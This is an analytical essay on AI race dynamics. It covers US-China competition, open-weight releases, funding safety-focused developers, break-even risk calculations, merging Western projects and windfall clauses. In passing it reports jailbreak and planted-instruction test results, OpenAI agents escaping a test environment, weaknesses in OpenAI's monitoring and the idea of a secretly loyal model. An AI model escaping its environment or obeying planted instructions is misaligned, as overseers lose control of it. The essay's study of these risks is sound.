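Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, the usual argument for hurrying is weaker than it looks, because American developers who move faster and release sooner also speed up their followers, and so keep only part of the lead they gain.

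### How Chinese competition can raise the danger

American officials often cite China as a reason to develop AI quickly. In a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Sacks argued that the United States couldn't afford to slow AI down with excessive regulation.

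In the 2013 race model, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, especially if enmity is high. Real developers act on how large they believe the lead is. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3 as having reset the race overnight, but a week later government tests showed that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at hacking. A headline like that does harm if it leads developers or officials to relax their precautions, whether or not it is accurate.

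Open weights add a danger that doesn't depend on who is ahead. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban users. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, everyone may therefore have only a few months to prepare before anyone can download an open-weight model with the same skill.

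In December 2025 the newsletter Transformer published *The problem with DeepSeek*, which criticised the company for releasing an open-weight model, V3.2, whose technical documentation didn't mention any safety testing before release. DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results, and V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But Transformer feared that such releases would encourage American companies to cut corners on safety testing too, since dangerous models would exist whatever they did.

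A year later, Chinese open-weight models are harder to dismiss as too weak to matter. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American testing bodies ran in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so real networks would often be harder to break into.

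In a different test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software it was attacking, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show that those models would have helped an ordinary user. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

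Distillation may make this worse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that copying a model's abilities this way can put powerful models into use without the original's safety measures.

Some developers also still publish too little about how they test their models, and not only in China. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to Mistral and xAI as well as DeepSeek.

Open weights reduce the danger of one developer dominating a government or company, because either can run its own copy of a model. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to the company's spring 2026 report. Chip controls delay dangerous abilities, but they may also add risk by putting Chinese start-ups under more financial strain, since a company that must release something to survive may be tempted to skip tests.

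### Chinese rules and safety promises

China has had binding rules for public AI services since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. Companies must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion, and register its algorithms, before offering it to people in mainland China. The measures don't apply to systems that a developer hasn't offered to the public there, so they wouldn't cover an accident during training. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control, but it isn't binding.

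Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of 16 companies that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish plans for managing severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. DeepSeek released V3.2 a year later, apparently without publishing any safety tests, so these promises are only weak evidence of what developers do.

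Chinese officials also warn about AI's threats to security and governance, according to The Korea Times. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times says Xi's principles for AI include keeping it "always under human control", but he didn't agree to slow development when he visited Washington in September 2026. The piece argues that he had little reason to, because China was narrowing the gap with the United States and adding electricity much faster. A slowdown would have limited China's progress just as those advantages began to matter.

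### Does fear of China outrun the evidence?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks Americans overestimate several of these advantages. Qian accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips. On data, only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese, so developers in both countries mostly train on the same, largely Western internet. Chinese companies also have little incentive to share their private data with one another.

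Her evidence on talent is less complete. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. But 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. This is compatible with the retention figure, which covers only researchers who had already left China.

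On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that a longer lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how long would be enough. Her larger point is that if any lead looks too short, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation. Anthropic, for example, argues that a commanding lead by 2028 would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. But the leader has to choose to use its lead for safety, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google as well as with Moonshot.

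Her argument is fairly strong on whether China is about to overtake the United States. It's less reassuring about misuse, because developers six months behind can still release an open-weight model that criminals find useful.

### The view from Beijing

The Chinese government rejects the idea that American calls for a slowdown are mainly about safety. After Amodei published his essay, a foreign ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper sound global governance of AI. Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted Chinese analysts who said more bluntly that the leading American companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers against everyone else. Large companies can afford audits and tests that smaller rivals often can't.

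The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that the company planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, and Anthropic was still signing very large contracts for computing power. Sacks, who disagrees with Beijing on most issues, also called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

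This criticism has some merit, since Amodei's plan would tighten chip controls on China while asking it to accept similar limits on the pace of development. But the plan could serve Amodei's interests and still reduce a real danger. The claim that American companies hadn't slowed down at all is also too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training that summer, if only for weeks. China has commercial interests too, because its cheap open-weight models win customers from American companies.

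Beijing's supporters have a better case on distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are treating a widely accepted technique as theft and a security threat. CNAS (2026), an American security think-tank, agrees that distillation has many legitimate uses and notes that OpenAI sells tools for it. The complaint against Chinese developers concerns hidden, large-scale use that breaks the companies' terms of service.

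### Whose values the models carry

Some fear that if Chinese developers win the competition, AI systems will reflect the values of the Chinese Communist Party. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines the state. Developers who offer them to the Chinese public therefore have to align their models partly with the state, even if their users would prefer otherwise.

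In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. This supports the idea that political rules affect what models tell people, but CAISI tested only one Chinese developer. It also counted only Chinese narratives, so the study can't show whether American models favour their own government's claims. The US commerce secretary presented the study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI".

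The same study measured security, which matters more for misuse and control. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when they were combined with a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Nationality doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since a model from Nvidia, an American company, did worst in Gray Swan's test of planted instructions.

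None of these tests measures the risk that people lose control of an AI system. A model can avoid every topic Beijing has banned and do exactly what its operators intend, or discuss those topics freely and still break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. American and Chinese developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so replacing one country's political values with the other's wouldn't make a model easier to correct or switch off. OpenAI's incidents don't prove that American systems are harder to control, because Chinese developers may have had similar incidents without reporting them.

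Political alignment matters much more for the risk of concentrated power, because a state could turn a capable and obedient system against its critics. An American government or company could also misuse such a system, but people in the United States can still challenge the misuse through courts, elections and a free press. People who trust these checks have good reason to prefer an American lead, even if they do not believe American models are less likely to escape control.

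## Funding and speeding up projects meant to embed human values

For more than a decade, donors, investors and engineers have supported values-focused projects, meaning developers founded or funded mainly so that their systems follow human-compatible values. They are choosing between companies, much as people who want the United States to stay ahead because they trust its institutions are choosing between countries.

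### The argument and its origins

The argument for supporting them has three steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whether or not any particular group takes part.
2. How that AI behaves will depend a good deal on its builder's values and care.
3. People who want a good outcome should therefore help the most careful builder, either to finish first or to become important enough for others to adopt its standards.

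Finishing first and setting standards are different goals, since a developer in third place could still invent a test that all its rivals adopt.

Writers on "friendly AI", such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, worried early on about how careful AI builders would be. Armstrong and colleagues describe the purpose of friendly AI research as designing precautions that ensure an AI has human-compatible values. That purpose is a reason to do the research before AI becomes much more powerful, but it doesn't obviously require founding a company.

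According to Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Elon Musk first hoped that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge from AI, but Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told him that the AI would follow them there. In 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit to work on safer AI. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to build cutting-edge systems itself because advocating for policy and safety would not be enough.

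Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that many safety methods work only on large models. It adds that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If future models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

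Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of research could speed up a dangerous technology. It also worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

### What has to be true

A values-focused project lowers the danger only if several things hold:

- It can build human-compatible values into its systems and check that they are there.
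- It takes the place of more dangerous developers.
- It spends any lead on safety.
- Its rivals don't speed up much in reply.
- It keeps its aims when they cost it money.

A developer can intend to build human values into its systems without knowing how to do it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. Until somebody finds a way, people may trust a well-meaning developer more than they should.

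A lead over competitors improves safety only if the developer uses the time for tests or repairs it would otherwise have skipped. If a company spends all of a six-month lead training its next model, the lead increases its sales but doesn't improve safety.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet together. A project good enough to take a rival's place will also worry that rival, giving it a reason to hurry. The project also needs billions of dollars to stay near the front, and the investors and customers who provide the money may not share its aims.

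### A break-even illustration

A small calculation shows how the conditions interact. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of disaster is R if an existing developer wins and r if the new project wins, which has probability q. By entering, the project makes the others hurry and adds d to their risk. The total risk changes from R to

qr + (1 − q)(R + d),

which is an improvement only if

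q(R + d − r) > d.

If R is 20%, r is 10% and q is 25%, the project lowers the total risk only if d is below 3.3 percentage points. The total falls to 19% when d is 2 points and rises to 21.3% when d is 5 points.

The table gives the largest d, in percentage points, at which the project still breaks even, with R fixed at 20%.

| Project's chance of winning (q) | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
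| 5% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A strong project can provoke its rivals more than a weak one can before the harm outweighs the benefit. But it will probably provoke them more, so d is likely to rise with q.

How much the project helps depends heavily on which developer it displaces. Suppose there are two existing developers, equally likely to win, with risks of 12% and 28%. If the newcomer takes its 25% chance of winning entirely from the careless one, the total risk falls from 20% to 15.5%, before counting d. If it takes that chance entirely from the careful one, the risk falls only to 19.5%, and d has to stay below 0.7 points for the project to reduce risk. The second case is plausible because a safety-minded newcomer competes with other careful developers for the same staff and donors. Anthropic's founders, for example,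 came from OpenAI, which had itself started as a safety-minded project.

Commercial pressure also shrinks the margin. If there is an even chance that the project ends up as careless as everybody else, the effect is the same as halving q, and the break-even d in the main example falls from 3.3 points to 1.4.

The result also depends heavily on how difficult the technical problem is. Anthropic considers an optimistic scenario, in which existing methods are largely sufficient, a pessimistic one, in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and an intermediate one, in which substantial work could prevent a catastrophe. In the optimistic scenario, R might be 2% and r 1%, so a project with a 25% chance of winning could add at most 0.3 percentage points to the others' risk before doing more harm than good. In the pessimistic scenario, R might be 80% and r 78%, and the limit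 would be 0.7 points. The case for helping a careful builder win is therefore strongest in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic plans to warn others of the danger.

If the project makes its rivals more careful, d is negative, and the project can lower the total risk even if it doesn't finish first. If q is 5%, r is 10% and d is −2 percentage points, the total risk falls to 17.6%. The most important question about a project that is unlikely to win is therefore whether d is positive or negative.

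All of this assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, unlike in Polborn's model.

The 2013 race model can also be used to calculate the break-even point. In its no-information version, halving enmity reduces risk as much as halving the number of teams, so adding a fifth team reduces risk only if enmity falls by more than 20%. With µ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 50% with four teams and 60% with five. Enmity would have to fall to 0.4 to bring the risk with five teams back down to 50%.

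A newcomer that everybody trusted could achieve this, but only narrowly. If each of the four existing teams were as happy for the newcomer to succeed as to succeed itself, but stayed as hostile to the other three, its average enmity towards its rivals would fall by a quarter. The risk would then be 47%, provided the newcomer took the same precautions as the rest. That much trust is unlikely in practice, as Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay suggests.

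### Early money for OpenAI

In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) shows that the money was mainly meant to buy influence over OpenAI. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member.

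Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk, and that a partner inside the company could encourage alignment research and learn about the field. It therefore gave OpenAI much more money than it gave those organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years to the institute, and Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

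The grant also shows how hard it is for a donor to judge who has the best intentions. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Its staff knew the people well and may have been right, but friends are less likely to judge one another's values impartially.

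*What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion, includes a reply about whether the grant sped OpenAI up, from somebody who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. The writer was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, which is hard to dispute because OpenAI was already more than a year old. Without the grant, the writer thought, OpenAI would most likely have needed new money sooner and so created its for-profit company earlier. Another participant asked whether OpenAI might instead have run out of money before it could persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. OpenAI had other significant funders, so the grant probably didn't decide its survival.

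The influence gained through the grant is harder to trace. The following year, OpenAI published its charter, which promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI credited the charter to feedback from many people inside and outside the company, so Karnofsky may have contributed, but nothing shows how much.

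OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, rather than compete with it, could have removed much of the reason to race if rivals had believed it. A company that would rather help a careful rival than beat it has very low enmity towards that rival. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects were safety-conscious and how close they were to AGI, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way to give the company good incentives.

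*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't include the promise to step aside that OpenAI made in its charter. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be the company's current view, but the charter was still on its website in June 2026, so OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn the promise.

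Altman's principles also revive an older idea, that distributing AI broadly would help make it safe. OpenAI stressed broad distribution when it launched, but Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous, and by 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view. In 2026 Altman put wide access first again, arguing that a few companies shouldn't control superintelligence. His approach relies on no developer winning outright, so it departs from the case for helping one careful developer win.

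OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the deletion to the 2024 version. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links it to the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. Mission statements are weak evidence about conduct, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, after it had dropped the word. Still, a donor who had relied on the original wording would have had no way to enforce it.

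### Anthropic and its rivals' standards

Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the race among AI developers. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it publicly only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its work on improving capabilities. That approach doesn't work for a company that leads, as Anthropic now does on some measures.

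Supporters of Anthropic often claim that it raises its rivals' standards. The best-known example is its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which has features in common with frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But *Two Anthropics*, a commentator's May 2026 blog post, points out that large companies facing similar regulatory pressure may have developed these frameworks in parallel. The post adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts.

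Another possible common source is METR, an outside evaluation group that has never trained a frontier model. Karnofsky describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how he and METR developed and pitched the basic idea in 2023, before he went to work for Anthropic. If the companies drew on METR's proposal, METR deserves some of the credit. Anthropic may still have made the idea more attractive by adopting it, since companies tend to take a rival's practice more seriously than a proposal from outside.

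Karnofsky gives better evidence that the policy changed Anthropic. He believes that without it, the company's models would have been much easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate on this, and the policy gave them a shared target. Even so, he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

The next level of safeguards would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He didn't think that would be a good idea for Anthropic, and the company has since loosened its commitment to pause. So the policy had a real effect when it required staff time and some inconvenience to customers, but the company weakened it when keeping to it might have meant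 falling behind other developers.

Karnofsky says he never meant these policies to make responsible companies slow down alone while others continued. That view is coherent, but if a careful developer will slow down only when its rivals do or when it is far ahead, helping it reach the front may lead to better safeguards without providing much extra time.

In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic kept its limits on military use. According to Desmarais, the government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and ordering federal staff to stop using Claude. Customers reacted differently, sending Claude to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

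OpenAI responded to the same dispute by signing its own deal with the department on 28 February. If Anthropic's refusal had raised the industry's standard, its closest rival might have refused too. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in protest, which did OpenAI some harm but not enough to stop the deal.

### Did these projects add racers?

Hoffman made the strongest early case against OpenAI in April 2017. DeepMind was then widely regarded as the leading AI developer, and he argued that a comfortable lead would have let it check its work if it came close to building something really dangerous. With OpenAI as a credible competitor, DeepMind could no longer count on that lead, which made it more dangerous than it would have been alone. OpenAI also published much of its research, which could help developers who cared less about safety.

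Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's work had little to do with superintelligence. In that case it wouldn't start a dangerous race, but it would draw money, staff and attention away from people working on the problem directly. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to four AI risk groups combined.

Readers replied that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed, so the field had never been a contest between two companies. One reader, Andrew Schreiber, argued that DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo had done far more to start a race, because its victories alarmed governments and scientists across East Asia. Others thought people would take warnings about AI more seriously if they came from an organisation that was good at building it.

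The reply about other research groups is correct, but a company can employ excellent researchers without risking billions on one approach. Google and Meta gave large language models much higher priority after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI therefore seems to have sped up its rivals, though nobody knows when another company would have done the same.

Anthropic's founders contributed to this competition before they left OpenAI. According to the company, the founding team worked out how to predict a model's improvement from its size, then led the effort to train GPT-3, ChatGPT's forerunner. Anthropic said in 2023 that although it might prefer slower AI progress, it had to prepare for the progress it expected. But this expectation can be self-fulfilling, because each group that joins a race it thinks is inevitable gives the next group more reason to think the same.

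Two of the three developers now at the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as values-focused projects. This supports the criticism that the argument for having careful people build AI has led to more companies racing to build it. But these two companies also have the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings, which supports part of the case for founding them. Without them, Google might be further ahead and in less of a hurry, or less careful companies might have taken their place.

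Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for not pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had. On this view, how a careful developer uses its political influence could matter more than whether it enters the race.

### Two newer projects

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to avoid some of these pressures. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence without releasing other products first. 余 (2026) reports in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Sutskever thinks the usual approach of making language models bigger is yielding less and less, and that he wants something closer to how the human brain learns.

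A company without products doesn't have to match rivals' releases, but it still needs computing power. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI and gave it access to new chips that should increase its computing power tenfold, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The companies didn't disclose the sum, which 余 puts at $5 billion. SSI had previously raised about $2 billion, so that figure would fit the $7 billion total in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

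These investors will presumably want a return eventually. Globes wrote in August that SSI might soon unveil a product. Selling one before reaching superintelligence would depart from the original plan. SSI's secrecy also makes its central claim hard to assess. Nvidia received rare access to its research before investing, but a chipmaker looking for a good investment is not an independent safety evaluator. An unusual method could make SSI more likely to succeed where others fail, or lead it to make mistakes nobody else would.

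LawZero is a better test of whether a project can promote safe AI without joining the race. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit in June 2025, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's at €100 million, which together slightly exceed the announced maximum.

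LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to reason transparently and give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to monitor AI agents built by other companies. A system that only predicts whether an agent's next action will cause harm might be easier to trust than a second agent with its own aims. In July, LawZero published a mathematical framework for a safety case and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

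A formal argument is better than relying on the founder's good character, because other researchers can check it for mistakes. But a proof about an ideal predictor applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model meets the proof's assumptions. These assumptions are hardest to check in very capable systems, and nobody has yet shown that Scientist AI works at the frontier of AI capability.

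LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Public money may protect it from the market, but also ties it more closely to governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants advanced systems that reflect Canadian values and protect Canadian interests, and his German counterpart spoke of technological sovereignty. Those aims are compatible with safety today, but could conflict with it if either government wanted a competitive national model more than a cautious one.

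### Four ways to spend the money

In 2017, a $30 million gift brought Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. That is about 0.4% of what SSI has raised. A gift of that size would hardly affect a leading developer's speed today, and would probably buy little influence over its decisions. Large investors, governments and skilled engineers can still make a difference, so the break-even question matters more for them. They would need good reason to think the project will displace a worse one and its rivals won't react strongly. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives only mixed support for either belief.

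**Safety methods that any developer can use.** Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. In their model, if a new method cut the performance lost to each unit of safety by a tenth, the four teams in the earlier example would choose more safety, and the risk would fall from 50% to 44%. If it halved that loss, all four would take full precautions. Adding a fifth, equally hostile team would raise the risk to 60%.

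In the break-even example, a method that lowered every developer's risk by a twentieth would reduce the total from 20% to 19%. The new developer achieves the same reduction when d is 2 points, but funding the method doesn't require the donor to guess who will win.

Funding and speeding up these projects works only if developers adopt the methods they produce. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and others formed an alliance to build and share open-source AI safety tools. 余 reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't among its founding members. They could presumably use the tools anyway, but joining would have been a better sign that they intended to.

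Some safety methods also make AI more useful and so speed up the race among developers. Anthropic thinks training models on human feedback was safety research, but notes that people in the field still argue about this because it also made the models more valuable. Methods for finding faults are probably less likely to speed up the race than methods for making a model more helpful.

In 2023, Anthropic argued that safety research needs frontier models, which is a reason to do this work inside a leading company. That argument is weaker now because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so outside researchers with enough computing power can study strong models without building their own. They still can't see how a closed model behaves during training or test the most capable systems before release.

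Funding independent evaluators doesn't add another competitor to the race, and evaluators can check whether a developer is as careful as it claims. For example, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. However, evaluators depend on developers for access, and those that also depend on them for money have a reason to be lenient. Donors can remove the financial dependence.

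Funders can also pay for better tests. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a well-funded randomised trial. If a rich developer can't settle this question about its own models, evaluators need better methods as well as more access. Until evaluators have both, governments may often have to act on unclear evidence.

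A government that funds an AI model can pay for work with no commercial return and accept delays that investors wouldn't. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope that a publicly funded model would make private competitors more cautious. That would depend on the government continuing to put safety first, which would be harder once a rival country took the lead.

The effect of a public model also depends on its purpose. If it competes with the leading companies for users and prestige, it may push them to hurry. A monitoring system such as the one LawZero is building can reduce the danger from other companies' models if those companies agree to use it. But they might also give their agents more freedom than they would risk without it, so governments that pay for such a system would be wise to require outside tests of how many harmful actions it misses.

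## Fewer projects, shared gains or an agreed pace

Companies and governments could change the terms on which AI developers compete by merging projects, sharing the winner's gains or slowing down together. Funding a careful developer leaves those terms unchanged. A donor can't make any of these changes alone, because each requires rival developers to agree.

### A single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the West merged all its work on AGI. The merged project would have no Western rival and so less reason to hurry. The gain might be modest, though, since teams inside one project can also compete, and regulation could restrain separate projects without a merger. A merger would also end some useful rivalry, because separate companies have a motive to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety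 research that makes them look more responsible.

The effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power should lengthen the lead, which would leave more time for testing. By the rule of thumb that each doubling of computing power gains a developer 3.25 months, three equal companies that pooled theirs would be about five months ahead of where each would be alone. But if China merged three equal developers of its own in response, the extra five months would disappear.

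A large state-backed project might also be slower and less inventive than competing companies. Forethought thinks China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause later, even if the project had a long lead.

The 2013 race model shows how much the benefit of merging Western teams could depend on China's reaction. Suppose three Western teams and one Chinese team are competing, none of them knows how capable any team is, µ = 1 and enmity is 0.5. The risk of disaster is 50%. Merging the Western teams leaves two teams and reduces the risk to zero. But if the merger alarmed both sides so much that enmity doubled to 1, the risk would return to 50%.

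With fewer projects, thieves would have fewer targets. If each of three projects independently had a 20% chance of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%, so a single project would be safer even if its own risk were twice as high, at 40%. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, and is unsure which effect would be larger. It is more hopeful about keeping models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources to try harder.

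Forethought opposes the merger mainly because it would concentrate power. If a company hides a dangerous flaw today, its rivals have the skill and motive to expose it, but a single project would have no rivals in the West. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems, so it could keep them for itself. It would also work closely with the government, which would make each a weaker check on the other. A coup would be easier too, because someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to one person and few outsiders would be able to find out.

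Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. Its argument relies partly on the view that governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between companies. Two years later, Congress hadn't passed a law to do this, which weakens the case for keeping several projects but doesn't reduce the dangers of having only one.

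The right number of projects also depends on whether the first very strong AI could keep its lead permanently. It might, if each generation helped to build the next much faster than rivals could catch up. If a developer is six months ahead and each generation takes four months, it completes one new generation before its rival reaches the developer's current level. If each generation takes a week, it completes 26.

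In the slow case, several systems of similar strength would coexist. People could learn from the faults of the early ones, and a company that came second would lose some customers but little else. Competition might still wear down the systems' values over time, as it does in Ely and Szentes's economy. In the fast case, people may get only one chance to choose the dominant system's values, so the case for ending the race before that choice is made is stronger. But nobody knows which case will arise, and in the slow one an early merger could create a dominant power that would never have existed otherwise.

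A narrower plan would centralise only the training of the most powerful models. Many companies could then adapt those models and compete to sell them, which would keep access wide. But Forethought points out that a central project could drop the rules for sharing its models more easily than it could escape real competitors, because its survival wouldn't depend on following those rules.

### Sharing the winnings

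Developers could also make losing the race less painful. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by AI companies to give away much of any extremely large profits, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added this promise to the 2013 race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

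Suppose the winner must donate a share t of its prize. Let w be how bad firms consider the donations, from 0 (as good as winning and keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the winner's AI works as intended, the result is worth 1 − tw to the winner. It is worth (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − w) to a loser, which dislikes the winner's profits but may quite like the donations. The difference is (1 − t)e. The donations drop out because the same causes get the money whoever wins. Dividing by the value of winning gives the effective enmity:

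e(1 − t)/(1 − tw).

The table applies the formulas of Bova and colleagues to their main example, with two firms, e = 0.5, µ = 2 and both firms' capabilities public.

| Share pledged | Risk of disaster, w = 0.2 | Firm's expected payoff, w = 0.2 | Risk of disaster, w = 0.6 | Firm's expected payoff, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 0.58 | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13.2% | 0.67 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
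| Nine-tenths | 3.0% | 0.77 | 5.3% | 0.41 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.40 |

Firms that like the causes enough gain by giving everything away, because the added safety is worth more to them than the lost profits, but every pledge in the table leaves firms worse off if they dislike the causes. Firms break even on a full pledge at about w = 0.42. With five firms, this threshold rises to 0.67 because the race is more dangerous and firms have more to gain from calming it.

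A firm that knows it is ahead can still gain by signing. Suppose a close rival has pushed the leader down to half precautions, and w is 0.2. A pledge of 56% is enough to bring the leader back to full precautions, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.89. A leader so far ahead that it already takes full precautions would only lose by signing.

The clause has serious limits. In this version, it takes effect only if every competitor signs. The winner may also break its promise, and a company with an enormous windfall might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. The clause also works only for prizes the winner can give away, such as money. A share of the profits would do little to reassure a developer that fears its rival will use AI to seize political or military control.

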